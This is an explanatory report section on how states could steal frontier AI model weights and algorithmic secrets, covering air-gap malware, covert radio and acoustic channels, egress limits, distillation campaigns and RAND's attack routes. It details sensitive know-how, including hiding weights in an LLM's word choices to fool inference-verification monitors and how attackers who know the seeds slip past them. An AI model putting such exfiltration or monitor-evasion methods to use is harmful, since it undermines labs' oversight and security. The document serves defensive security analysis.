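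Aschenbrenner's claim that states have breached an air-gapped atomic weapons programme is therefore well supported, if the Natanz plant counts as part of such a programme. For an AI lab, though, this is evidence about sabotage rather than theft, because Stuxnet could damage the plant's centrifuges without bringing any files back out.

### agent.btz and the Pentagon

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz reached classified US military networks. William Lynn wrote in 2010, when he was deputy secretary of defense, that the breach began when an infected memory stick was inserted into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm got into the networks of US Central Command, which directs American forces in that region, and copied itself to other drives that people plugged in. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming it, and other officials suspected Russia. Some military insiders told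 Wired that they doubted it was a deliberate spying operation.

The agent.btz worm could get onto classified networks but could not send anything directly from there to the internet. According to the Washington Post, an NSA analyst discovered it in October 2008 after noticing its attempts to make contact. Kaspersky later found that the worm also wrote a file to memory sticks with details of the infected computer and a log of the worm's activity. A stick later plugged into an internet-connected computer could have carried this information out, but there is no public proof that the attackers obtained any secrets this way.

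The military's clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took about 14 months. In November 2008 the Pentagon banned memory sticks and other removable drives, and it didn't relax the ban until February 2010. The incident also helped persuade the government to set up US Cyber Command. Isolation limited what the worm could send and led to its discovery, but a crude program on a memory stick still forced the military to change how it moved files for more than a year.

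### Seventeen sets of tools, one kind of carrier

In December 2021 the Slovak security company ESET compared all 17 publicly known sets of malicious tools built to attack isolated networks. All of them crossed the air gap on USB drives, attacked Windows computers, and were used for some form of espionage. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcuts or the automatic-start feature to run their code. ESET found no case of attackers crossing the gap by radio, sound or light, although researchers have shown that this is possible.

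Some of the tools could send commands in and files out on a USB drive without the knowledge of the ordinary user carrying it. Others needed an insider's help. Attacks on isolated networks are especially likely to go unnoticed, because antivirus companies learn about most attacks from reports their software sends over the internet. A USB drive is also easier to examine afterwards than a radio signal that nobody recorded. The survey therefore can't rule out rarer methods, but its findings make USB drives the obvious place for defenders to start.

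### GoldenJackal

In October 2024 ESET described GoldenJackal, a group of unknown nationality that had built tools to get into isolated networks and bring data back out. The group used them against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021.

The group first infected a computer with an internet connection, by a method that ESET could not establish. When someone plugged a memory stick into that computer, a program called GoldenDealer hid malicious files on it. The user then took the stick to an isolated computer and probably started the infection there by opening a program disguised as a folder. GoldenDealer gathered information about the isolated computer and hid it on the stick. When the stick was plugged back into the connected computer, GoldenDealer sent this information to the attackers, who could choose another program for the stick to carry to the isolated computer. One such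 program, GoldenRobo, collected files for the attackers.

The speed of the operation therefore depended on how often people used the USB stick. If an employee used it only once a week, an instruction and its answer could take two weeks. GoldenJackal evidently accepted this delay. ESET found that the group used a second, more modular set of tools against a European government organisation between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET thought it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years.

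The group needed separate programs to infect USB sticks, gather files and send them out, and each program could leave traces on connected computers. Isolation made the work harder and slower but did not prevent repeated attempts. Several years passed before ESET published the full method.

### New USB tools in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 IBM reported SnakeDisk, a USB worm that it attributed to Mustang Panda, an espionage group aligned with China. SnakeDisk hides the files on a memory stick and leaves a program in their place, so a user trying to open them may run the program by mistake. The worm then installs Yokai, a back door that lets the attackers run commands on the computer.

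SnakeDisk runs only on computers with an internet address in Thailand. This check keeps the worm away from unintended victims, but it should also stop the worm from running on a computer with no internet connection. Yokai also needs a connection to receive commands. The case shows that state-linked groups still use memory sticks to spread malware, but it is weak evidence that they steal files from isolated networks this way.

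In February 2026, the security company Zscaler reported that the North Korean group APT37 has a tool, THUMBSBD, that uses a hidden folder on removable drives to take commands to isolated computers and bring stolen data back. The tool's design makes it fairly clear that the group aims to breach isolated networks, but not how often it has succeeded.

Blocking USB drives, as the Pentagon did, would have interrupted every method in ESET's survey. A less disruptive rule is to let files in only through a separate computer that checks them, and to forbid staff from returning a drive to a connected computer after using it on the isolated network. The ban on returning drives matters most against spies, because tools such as GoldenDealer and THUMBSBD depend on the drive going back to a connected computer. That ban would not have protected Natanz, where the attackers did not need to get data out and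 an engineer may have brought their code in with the equipment.

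## Getting data out, and why the size of model weights matters

If staff never take a drive from an isolated network back to a connected computer, spies need another way to get information out. They can eavesdrop on signals that computers give off by accident, or use malware to make a computer send signals on purpose. Spies can get a password out this way within seconds, but the weights of a large model could take centuries.

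### What computers give off by accident

A computer's cables emit weak radio waves, its power use changes with the work it is doing, and each key on its keyboard makes a slightly different sound. When signals like these reveal information, specialists call them compromising emanations. TEMPEST, originally a US government code name, now refers both to attacks that exploit them and to defenses against those attacks. An eavesdropper doesn't have to infect the computer, but needs a receiver nearby and gets only what the machine happens to leak.

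For decades, spies have stolen data by picking up the signals that equipment gives off. According to RAND, the US government has known of the problem since the Second World War, though the first unclassified paper on it appeared only in 1985. In one operation, the CIA studied the signals from an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. The US Navy warned in a 1988 manual that foreign governments "continually engage in attacks" of this kind. The public examples are old, but eavesdropping leaves no trace on the target, so recent cases would be hard to discover.

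The equipment has become cheap. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment, and others who in 2023 worked out passwords from a phone recording of typing. These were experiments, but they make two items on Aschenbrenner's list believable: theft through electromagnetic emissions, and working out a password from a computer's noise. A spy who has already hijacked an employee's phone could try the typing attack without entering the building.

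Nobody has shown that an eavesdropper could collect a whole model this way. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible because the weights are too large and the leaks too slow. But its experts disagreed more about attacks through such leaks than about most other methods, and AI chips are new enough that researchers are still finding out what information they leak.

### Malware that turns a computer into a transmitter

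In 1998 researchers showed that software could control the radio emissions of a display cable, according to *PowerHammer* (2018). An attacker therefore doesn't have to wait for a secret to leak. Malware can look for it and send it out through a covert channel, which is a path that wasn't designed to carry data.

Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has built many such channels. All of them require a nearby receiver, such as an infected phone, and malware already on the isolated computer. Real attackers have used USB drives to get malware onto isolated computers.

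*MAGNETO* (2018) explains that AirHopper, which Guri's team developed in 2014, makes a computer's video cable emit signals in the FM radio band, which a nearby smartphone can receive. The team reported 13 to 60 bytes per second over up to seven metres. Fansmitter, from 2016, changes the speed of the computer's fans so that their noise carries the data. It reached up to 900 bits per hour over up to eight metres. In Guri's *RAMBO* (2024), the computer's memory acts as the radio transmitter and sends hundreds of bits per second.

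Defenders can't easily close every channel. Removing a computer's speakers doesn't stop Fansmitter, which was designed for computers without them. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure, blocks radio waves, but *ODINI* (2018) describes how malware can send data out of one through magnetic fields. Other experiments sent data through indicator lights, heat and the building's power lines. Distance is a more general defence, since a receiver in the next building would miss most of these signals.

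All of this comes from laboratories, whereas the real attack tools in ESET's survey all relied on USB drives. RAND lists badBIOS as an example of malware that communicated across an air gap, but that claim is based on one researcher's account from 2013, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

A spy may have a better chance with an accidental network connection. Many secret US networks run software that constantly tries to reach the internet, to test whether they are isolated. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. An attacker can also try to provoke a connection by breaking an important service, hoping staff will plug in outside equipment to repair it. An accidental connection could be far faster than any of Guri's channels, though it may not last long.

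### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte. Its weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to send them is

time in seconds = 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ bits sent per second

The table compares this with an encryption key of 256 bits and a page of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits.

| Speed | Comparable channel | 256-bit key | One page of text | 1 TB of weights |
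|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 bits per hour | Fansmitter at its best | 17 minutes | 27 hours | About a million years |
| 1 kbit/s | Somewhat faster than *RAMBO* | A quarter of a second | 24 seconds | 254 years |
| 10 Mbit/s | A slow internet connection | Almost instant | Almost instant | 9 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | A fast office connection | Almost instant | Almost instant | 2.2 hours |

A thief can make the file smaller. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits for each weight, which would halve the file. Many large models are also divided into parts called experts, of which only some work on any given word, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Combining the two gives

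8 trillion × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1 trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes

At 1 kbit/s this would still take 32 years. Ten infected computers, each with its own receiver, could finish in a little over three years if their signals did not interfere, but by then the model would probably be out of date. Over a slow internet connection, the same reduction cuts the transfer time from nine days to 28 hours. Shrinking the file therefore helps a thief most when the connection is already fairly fast. A quarter of a model may be useless, but RAND advises labs to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size.

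Carrying out a drive is faster than using any of these channels. A terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone, and someone who copies a terabyte of weights and leaves the building within an hour has moved them at an average of 2.2 Gbit/s. People can also take out ideas without a drive, and RAND points out that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer".

### What a slow channel can steal

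Passwords and encryption keys are the obvious targets. A stolen key can unlock an encrypted copy of the weights that the thief gets elsewhere, such as from a backup. A stolen password may let the thief log in to a faster network.

The size of model weights does not protect the algorithmic secrets used to train them, which Aschenbrenner considered more urgent to protect than the weights. An idea that fits on one page would take 24 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s. A training program with 50,000 lines of about 40 characters each is two megabytes, which would take about four and a half hours at the same rate. The malware would first have to find the right file, which can be difficult without instructions from outside.

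### Limits on outgoing traffic

A lab can make large weights slow to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its network. For researchers who need to run their own programs on the weights, RAND suggests a server that accepts any amount of data but sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 900 bits per second, similar to Guri's radio channels. At that rate, copying out a 1 TB model would take about 285 years.

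RAND also suggests a looser arrangement that lets up to 50 approved researchers each take out one gigabyte a month. A thief using one account would need 83 years to take out a terabyte. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two and a half months for the reduced copy. The quota strongly limits a single dishonest researcher but does little to stop a state that has taken over the whole account system.

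At its fourth security level, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit on data transfer, for instance with cables that cannot carry data any faster. An intruder who controls all the software still can't speed up such a cable. The limit covers all continuous connections between the protected computers and the outside, and RAND's example is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kbit/s.

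How much this protects depends on how long an intruder stays undetected:

data stolen = permitted rate × time before discovery

The attackers at F5 had access to its systems for more than a year and a half. At 50 gigabytes a year, they could have taken 75 gigabytes, which is less than a tenth of the full model but more than half of the reduced copy. RAND says more research is needed to choose the right threshold.

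For the fully isolated networks at its highest security level, RAND permits up to 50 gigabytes of data to leave each month. This is more than the 5% limit would allow for a 1 TB model, and the reduced copy could leave in two and a half months. The main protection is that several people must review and approve everything that leaves, including disks and paper, and that such transfers should be rare.

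Anthropic was already using a version of this defence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Unusual traffic can reveal a theft in progress, which the company's security systems can then block. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very hard for a thief to remove the weights unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the company. This implies that they were not yet that low. In its full report, Anthropic presented these and related measures as protection against non-state attackers.

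The controls also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which the company says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A lab that doesn't know its normal traffic can't set a sensible limit or recognise unusual transfers.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have had different systems in mind, since a limit is much easier to tolerate on a research server that returns a few test results than on servers that handle requests from millions of customers.

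### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A model that serves customers has to send out a lot of data. For example, if a 1,000-gigabyte model sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, its answers could in principle carry out a full copy of its weights every day. That traffic is more than 7,000 times what a limit of 50 gigabytes a year would allow. A lab could divide its customers among thousands of systems, each with its own limit, but an attacker who controlled many of them could take a different piece of the weights from each.

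*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls a server that runs the model and has an accomplice posing as a customer. Sending the weights as long rows of numbers would be easy to spot, so the attacker hides them in normal text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several tokens are often plausible. The attacker could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The answer would read normally, and the accomplice could recover the hidden data from the choice of words.

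To detect this, a lab can check whether the model would have chosen those words. A model normally picks at random among plausible words, using randomness that the computer generates from a starting number called a seed. The lab records each question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then repeats a random sample of the calculations with the same seeds. This takes less computation than writing the answers again, because the server can check all the words of a finished answer at once. If the first server returned the model's real output, the two results should almost always match.

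They don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers, and the order in which a chip adds them can change the result very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues therefore calculate how likely an honest server would be to produce each token with that seed, and flag the tokens that are too unlikely. To avoid detection, an attacker can hide data only in the small differences that also occur in honest answers.

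On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the original. Stealing the example 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, a large improvement for a defence that doesn't limit customers' traffic. But a thief who needed only the reduced 125 GB copy could take it in about 25 days, which is less time than Midnight Blizzard spent inside Microsoft before anyone noticed. The tests also used models far smaller than those the leading labs sell. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

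False alarms were a serious problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. This rule flagged almost all honest traffic, yet missed an attacker who did not know the seeds. Their own method, which adds up weak evidence over many answers, caught this attacker quickly on all four models tested. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the earlier paper left open how a lab should combine the warnings.

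An attacker who knew the seeds could do better by changing only tokens that were almost tied. On some models, such an attacker could hide a few hundredths of a bit in each token without being detected in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that this rate may be too slow for stealing weights but is not slow enough to protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, for example, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or some 6,400 words of ordinary answers.

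The method also relies on parts of the system that a state might attack. The checking server and the records must be trustworthy, and the attacker must not be able to predict which answers the lab will check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that data cannot leave any other way, such as on an employee's laptop or a stolen server.

### Copies that never cross the monitored network

Labs sometimes have good reasons to move all the weights at once, such as opening a new data centre. A spy who can get a fraudulent copy approved doesn't need to send it slowly. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy. It also warns that many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give their users full access to the weights, so a lab may have to change how its researchers work before an output limit offers much protection.

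Thieves can also take the hardware. RAND cites a robbery, reported in 2007, in which masked thieves overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Limits on network traffic would not have prevented the theft. If the disks in a stolen server are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere, the thief can't read the weights. But the key is small enough to leak through the slowest channels described here, so a state could steal the disks in one operation and the key in another.

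## What is known about espionage against AI labs

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading lab's model. The known cases instead involve files about Google's AI computers, the email accounts of OpenAI's staff, conversations on the company's internal forum, and the answers that American models give to customers. The evidence ranges from a jury's verdict to stories about unnamed companies.

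### Linwei Ding and Google's AI computers

The best-documented thief of AI secrets is Linwei Ding, the Google employee whose indictment Aschenbrenner cites. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to his personal account on Google's cloud service from May 2022 to May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Their 2025 indictment alleged that he took more than 1,000 files, but at the trial they said more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

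The files covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They could help a rival build data centres for training large models, but the public descriptions don't suggest that they included a model's weights. Ding's job gave him access to the files, so he didn't need an exploit.

Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

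In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, said the thefts were for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He left the trade-secret convictions in place.

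The ruling concerns what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. The Zhisuan document dates from November 2023, and he applied to a Chinese government talent programme later that year, so both are weak evidence of what he intended during the thefts. The case proves that an employee stole AI secrets while pursuing business in China, but it has not been proven that the Chinese government had any part in the thefts.

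On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today (2026) reports an additional fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's sentence is still only about a seventh as long as the one Peter Williams received for selling exploits. It may not deter an engineer who hopes to build a company on stolen files. The State Department has also sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

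### Two attacks on OpenAI

In May 2024 a source warned OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a group suspected of working from China, was sending malicious emails to some of the company's employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes how the group posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems". Opening the shortcut inside would have displayed a list of ordinary-looking error messages while installing SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker run commands, take screenshots and copy files.

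The attack relied on an employee opening an attachment, so attackers weaker than a state could easily have carried it out. OpenAI said its security systems had kept the emails out of employees' work accounts. The group also emailed employees' personal accounts, which an employer controls much less, and OpenAI gave no details about those attempts.

Most of this account comes from the victim, although the security company Proofpoint supplied a copy of one of the emails. OpenAI also discovered that SweetSpecter was using ChatGPT. People using accounts that shared the group's infrastructure had asked about known vulnerabilities, sought help with code, and requested variations of a job recruitment message. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that its models had not given the group any new abilities.

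The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Algorithmic secrets like these are hardest to protect when employees discuss them, but colleagues have to explain their ideas to one another somewhere.

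OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI could have compared the intrusion with others it knew about. The public learned of it more than a year later, and only because people talked to a journalist.

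Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, but denied that his security concerns were the reason and rejected his description of the incident. His complaint about "random startup security" is therefore informed by his time inside a lab, but he was also in a dispute with that lab.

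### Claims about unnamed companies

In April 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI published a report on protecting an American project to build superintelligent AI. They said they had learned of an attack that stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. They did not name the company or the attackers. "Intellectual property" could mean anything from a floor plan to a model's weights, so this is not a confirmed weight theft.

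According to the same report, an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. The public version sensibly leaves out the method, which might help a saboteur, but without it independent engineers can't check the cost or the length of the outage. Cheap sabotage is plausible in principle, because a data centre depends on power and cooling equipment that can take months to replace.

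In 2026, the security company CrowdStrike attributed 58% of state attacks on technology firms to groups linked to China. The figure includes only attacks that CrowdStrike detected and could attribute. What it detects depends on who its customers are, so the figure probably omits American operations against Chinese companies. It also covers technology firms in general, a much larger group than AI labs, and does not measure how many attacks succeeded. It supports the widely held view that China is the busiest state attacker of Western technology companies.

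Criminals also steal from AI companies. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which sells AI tools and systems to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Investigators blamed the first on a well-known criminal group that wanted money. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used it to reach those machines and run their own program. They took datasets and other AI-related data. Without an investigation, observers could easily mistake an attack like this for espionage.

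Congress has started to ask companies directly. Representative Ro Khanna, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, wrote to five of them on 30 September 2026. Companies do not have to answer a letter from one member of Congress, and any answers would not be under oath. A committee with the power to demand documents could learn much more.

### Copying a model through its answers

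A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, it sends the model large numbers of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models against the owners' rules.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. These figures cover only the traffic Anthropic detected on its own service. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House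 committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

DeepSeek had Claude explain step by step how one might have reached a given answer, which produced examples of reasoning for training. It also had Claude grade answers, and could use the grades to reward its own model for good answers. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

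Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests. If Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the bill would be

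16,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $15 = $240,000

Long programming tasks would cost several times more, and the buyer still has to pay for training. But even a few million dollars is far less than the nearly $200 million that Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train.

Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure they used. It also says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is specific, but Anthropic has not published the underlying data. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the companies are its competitors and it uses the case to argue for limits on advanced chip exports to China.

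### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies claim that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their model development. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. Knowing about the extraction is a much weaker charge than directing it, so the advisory is not evidence of a state operation like the break-ins at Google and Microsoft.

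Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled certain models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but even then the dates would be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly, so nobody would need a fraudulent account to distil it. These errors are a reason to be careful with the rest of the list, but they do not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic had supported with its own evidence.

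China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in a commercial matter. The ministry has a point that distillation is common and that breaking a company's terms of use is different from breaking into its servers, but its defense of the technique doesn't address the main American complaint, which is about fake accounts and disguised locations.

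It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report has a classified annex, so the public can't see all of the evidence. The report also calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying all 16 million exchanges would have added only about 4% to that figure, by the rough calculation above. The real saving would come from not having to produce equally good training data without Claude. To measure it, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers, and no such comparison is public.

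The recommended defences can harm honest customers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies suggest that labs look for accounts that run around the clock, then alter the answers or switch the suspected account to a weaker model without saying so. A legitimate business that runs automated jobs all night could look the same and would receive worse answers without knowing why.

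### What only the weights give

Distillation trains a rival's model to imitate another model in the areas the rival queried, but it does not reproduce the original. The rival needs its own capable model to start from and chips to train it. Someone with stolen weights can skip that work but still needs chips to run the model.

| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | An imitation, best at the tasks it collected answers for | The complete model, including abilities nobody asked about |
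| Which models are exposed | Those that customers can use | Unreleased ones too |
| What the owner can do | Watch the questions, close accounts, alter answers | Nothing once the copy is outside |
| Requests the owner blocks | The model refuses, so there is little to learn from | The thief can try to remove the safeguards |
| How it ages | The copier can keep collecting from newer models | The copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, unless the thief trains it further |

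ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) lists missing safeguards among the main dangers of stolen weights. For an intelligence service, the difference between stealing weights and distilling a model is greatest when the model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. A lab can refuse to write exploits for customers, so a distiller learns little about writing them. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in cryptography in late 2026 can't be distilled from outside because outsiders can't query them.

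The two methods also call for different defences. The limits on outgoing data described earlier would do little against distillation, because the answers leave as normal customer traffic, and identity checks on customers won't stop an intruder who is already inside the lab.

### Why no theft of weights is on record

There are two ways to read the absence of a confirmed weight theft. Perhaps no state has managed it, or perhaps one has and the public doesn't know. How far the silence supports the first reading depends on how often such thefts become public. Suppose someone begins by thinking the two equally likely. If 80% of thefts became public, the silence should lower their estimate that one has happened from 50% to

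(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If only 10% became public, the silence should hardly change their mind:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

Nobody knows what percentage of thefts from AI labs become public, but there are reasons to think it is low. The lab would have to notice the theft, and someone would have to reveal it. The CIA did not notice that it had lost its hacking tools until WikiLeaks announced it. OpenAI noticed the 2023 intrusion but kept it from the public. A lab whose model weights were stolen would have even more to fear from its customers and investors, and the government might ask it to stay silent during an investigation, as the Justice Department asked F5 to do.

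Because model weights are large files, stealing them should at least be easier to notice than most spying, provided the lab monitors its outgoing traffic and the thief does not shrink the copy and send it out slowly.

The distillation campaigns are modest evidence that Chinese AI companies do not have the weights of the best American models. A company that had them could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, without fake accounts or the risk that the owner would tamper with the results. Yet the US agencies say Z.AI was still distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. But a company with an old stolen model would still want answers from newer ones. The argument also doesn't cover intelligence services, which could use stolen weights to find vulnerabilities without sharing the weights with a company that might expose the theft.

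The US government would also have had a reason to disclose a theft of model weights. In September its agencies publicly accused six companies of using models' answers to copy them, and a proven theft of weights would have been a far more serious charge. But agencies that learned of a theft by spying on the thief might keep it secret to protect their access.

In December 2026, people familiar with security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. RAND designed that level to stop criminals and insiders, not state operations. It seems more likely than not that Chinese AI companies lacked the weights of the models they were distilling. There is very little public evidence about whether an intelligence service has a copy of any leading model.

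The silence is even weaker evidence about algorithmic secrets, which people can reveal in conversation. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a rival had learned a training method from stolen messages or worked it out independently. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within two years. Neither Ding's uploads nor distillation settles whether he was right, because the uploads ended more than a year before the prediction and distillation mostly copies what a model can do without revealing how it was trained.

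## Protecting training infrastructure against states

Too little is publicly known about thefts from AI labs to show how an intelligence service would try to steal a model's weights. For its 2024 report, RAND therefore studied successful attacks on other targets, from banks to nuclear power plants, to identify methods that would also help a thief get closer to a lab's weights. It then chose defences against those methods.

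### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies and six were government security specialists. RAND listed a route of attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts said they knew of cases that had never become public. RAND relied on such private testimony for only a few advanced methods. The list has 38 routes in nine groups. The last column of the table lists some measures from RAND's five levels that defend against each group.

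| Group of attacks | Routes | Example | Measures that answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day | Fast updates (SL1 onwards); very little software on machines with access to the weights (SL3, SL4) |
| Misusing existing logins | 4 | Phishing an employee | Hardware security keys (SL2) |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Forging login tokens | Several independent layers of protection (SL3 to SL5) |
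| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy of the weights | A few centrally managed copies (SL3) |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with software used for training | As little outside code as possible; monitoring of suspicious questions (SL3) |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a computer's radio emissions | Isolation and shielding (SL4, SL5) |
| Physical access | 7 | Freezing memory chips to read the keys left in them | More guards and no personal devices (SL4); supervision of everyone who enters (SL5) |
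| Supply chain | 3 | Poisoning a software update | Audited hardware and software (SL4); only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers (SL5) |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee | A programme to detect insider threats (SL3); integrity tests (SL4) |

The experts rated how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed by each route, from 1 for low feasibility to 5 for high. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further steps. The imagined victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, so a high score doesn't mean that the attack would work against a well-protected lab. Because a state can try many times, a lab isn't necessarily safe from an attack with a low score.

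The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or verbal answers, which RAND combined into an approximate average. It ignored opinions that known cases contradicted. As with the security levels, the experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. They disagreed most about side channels (the signals that computers give off) and about whether states have direct access to large numbers of zero-days. For attacks specific to AI, they mostly agreed that nobody knows enough. Their views on how hard it would be to work out a model's weights from its answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

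The dispute over how many zero-days an attacker might have affects how a lab should build its defences. If an attacker with two zero-days gets past two barriers, monitoring software could still catch the next step, but one with 50 can probably defeat the monitoring software too.

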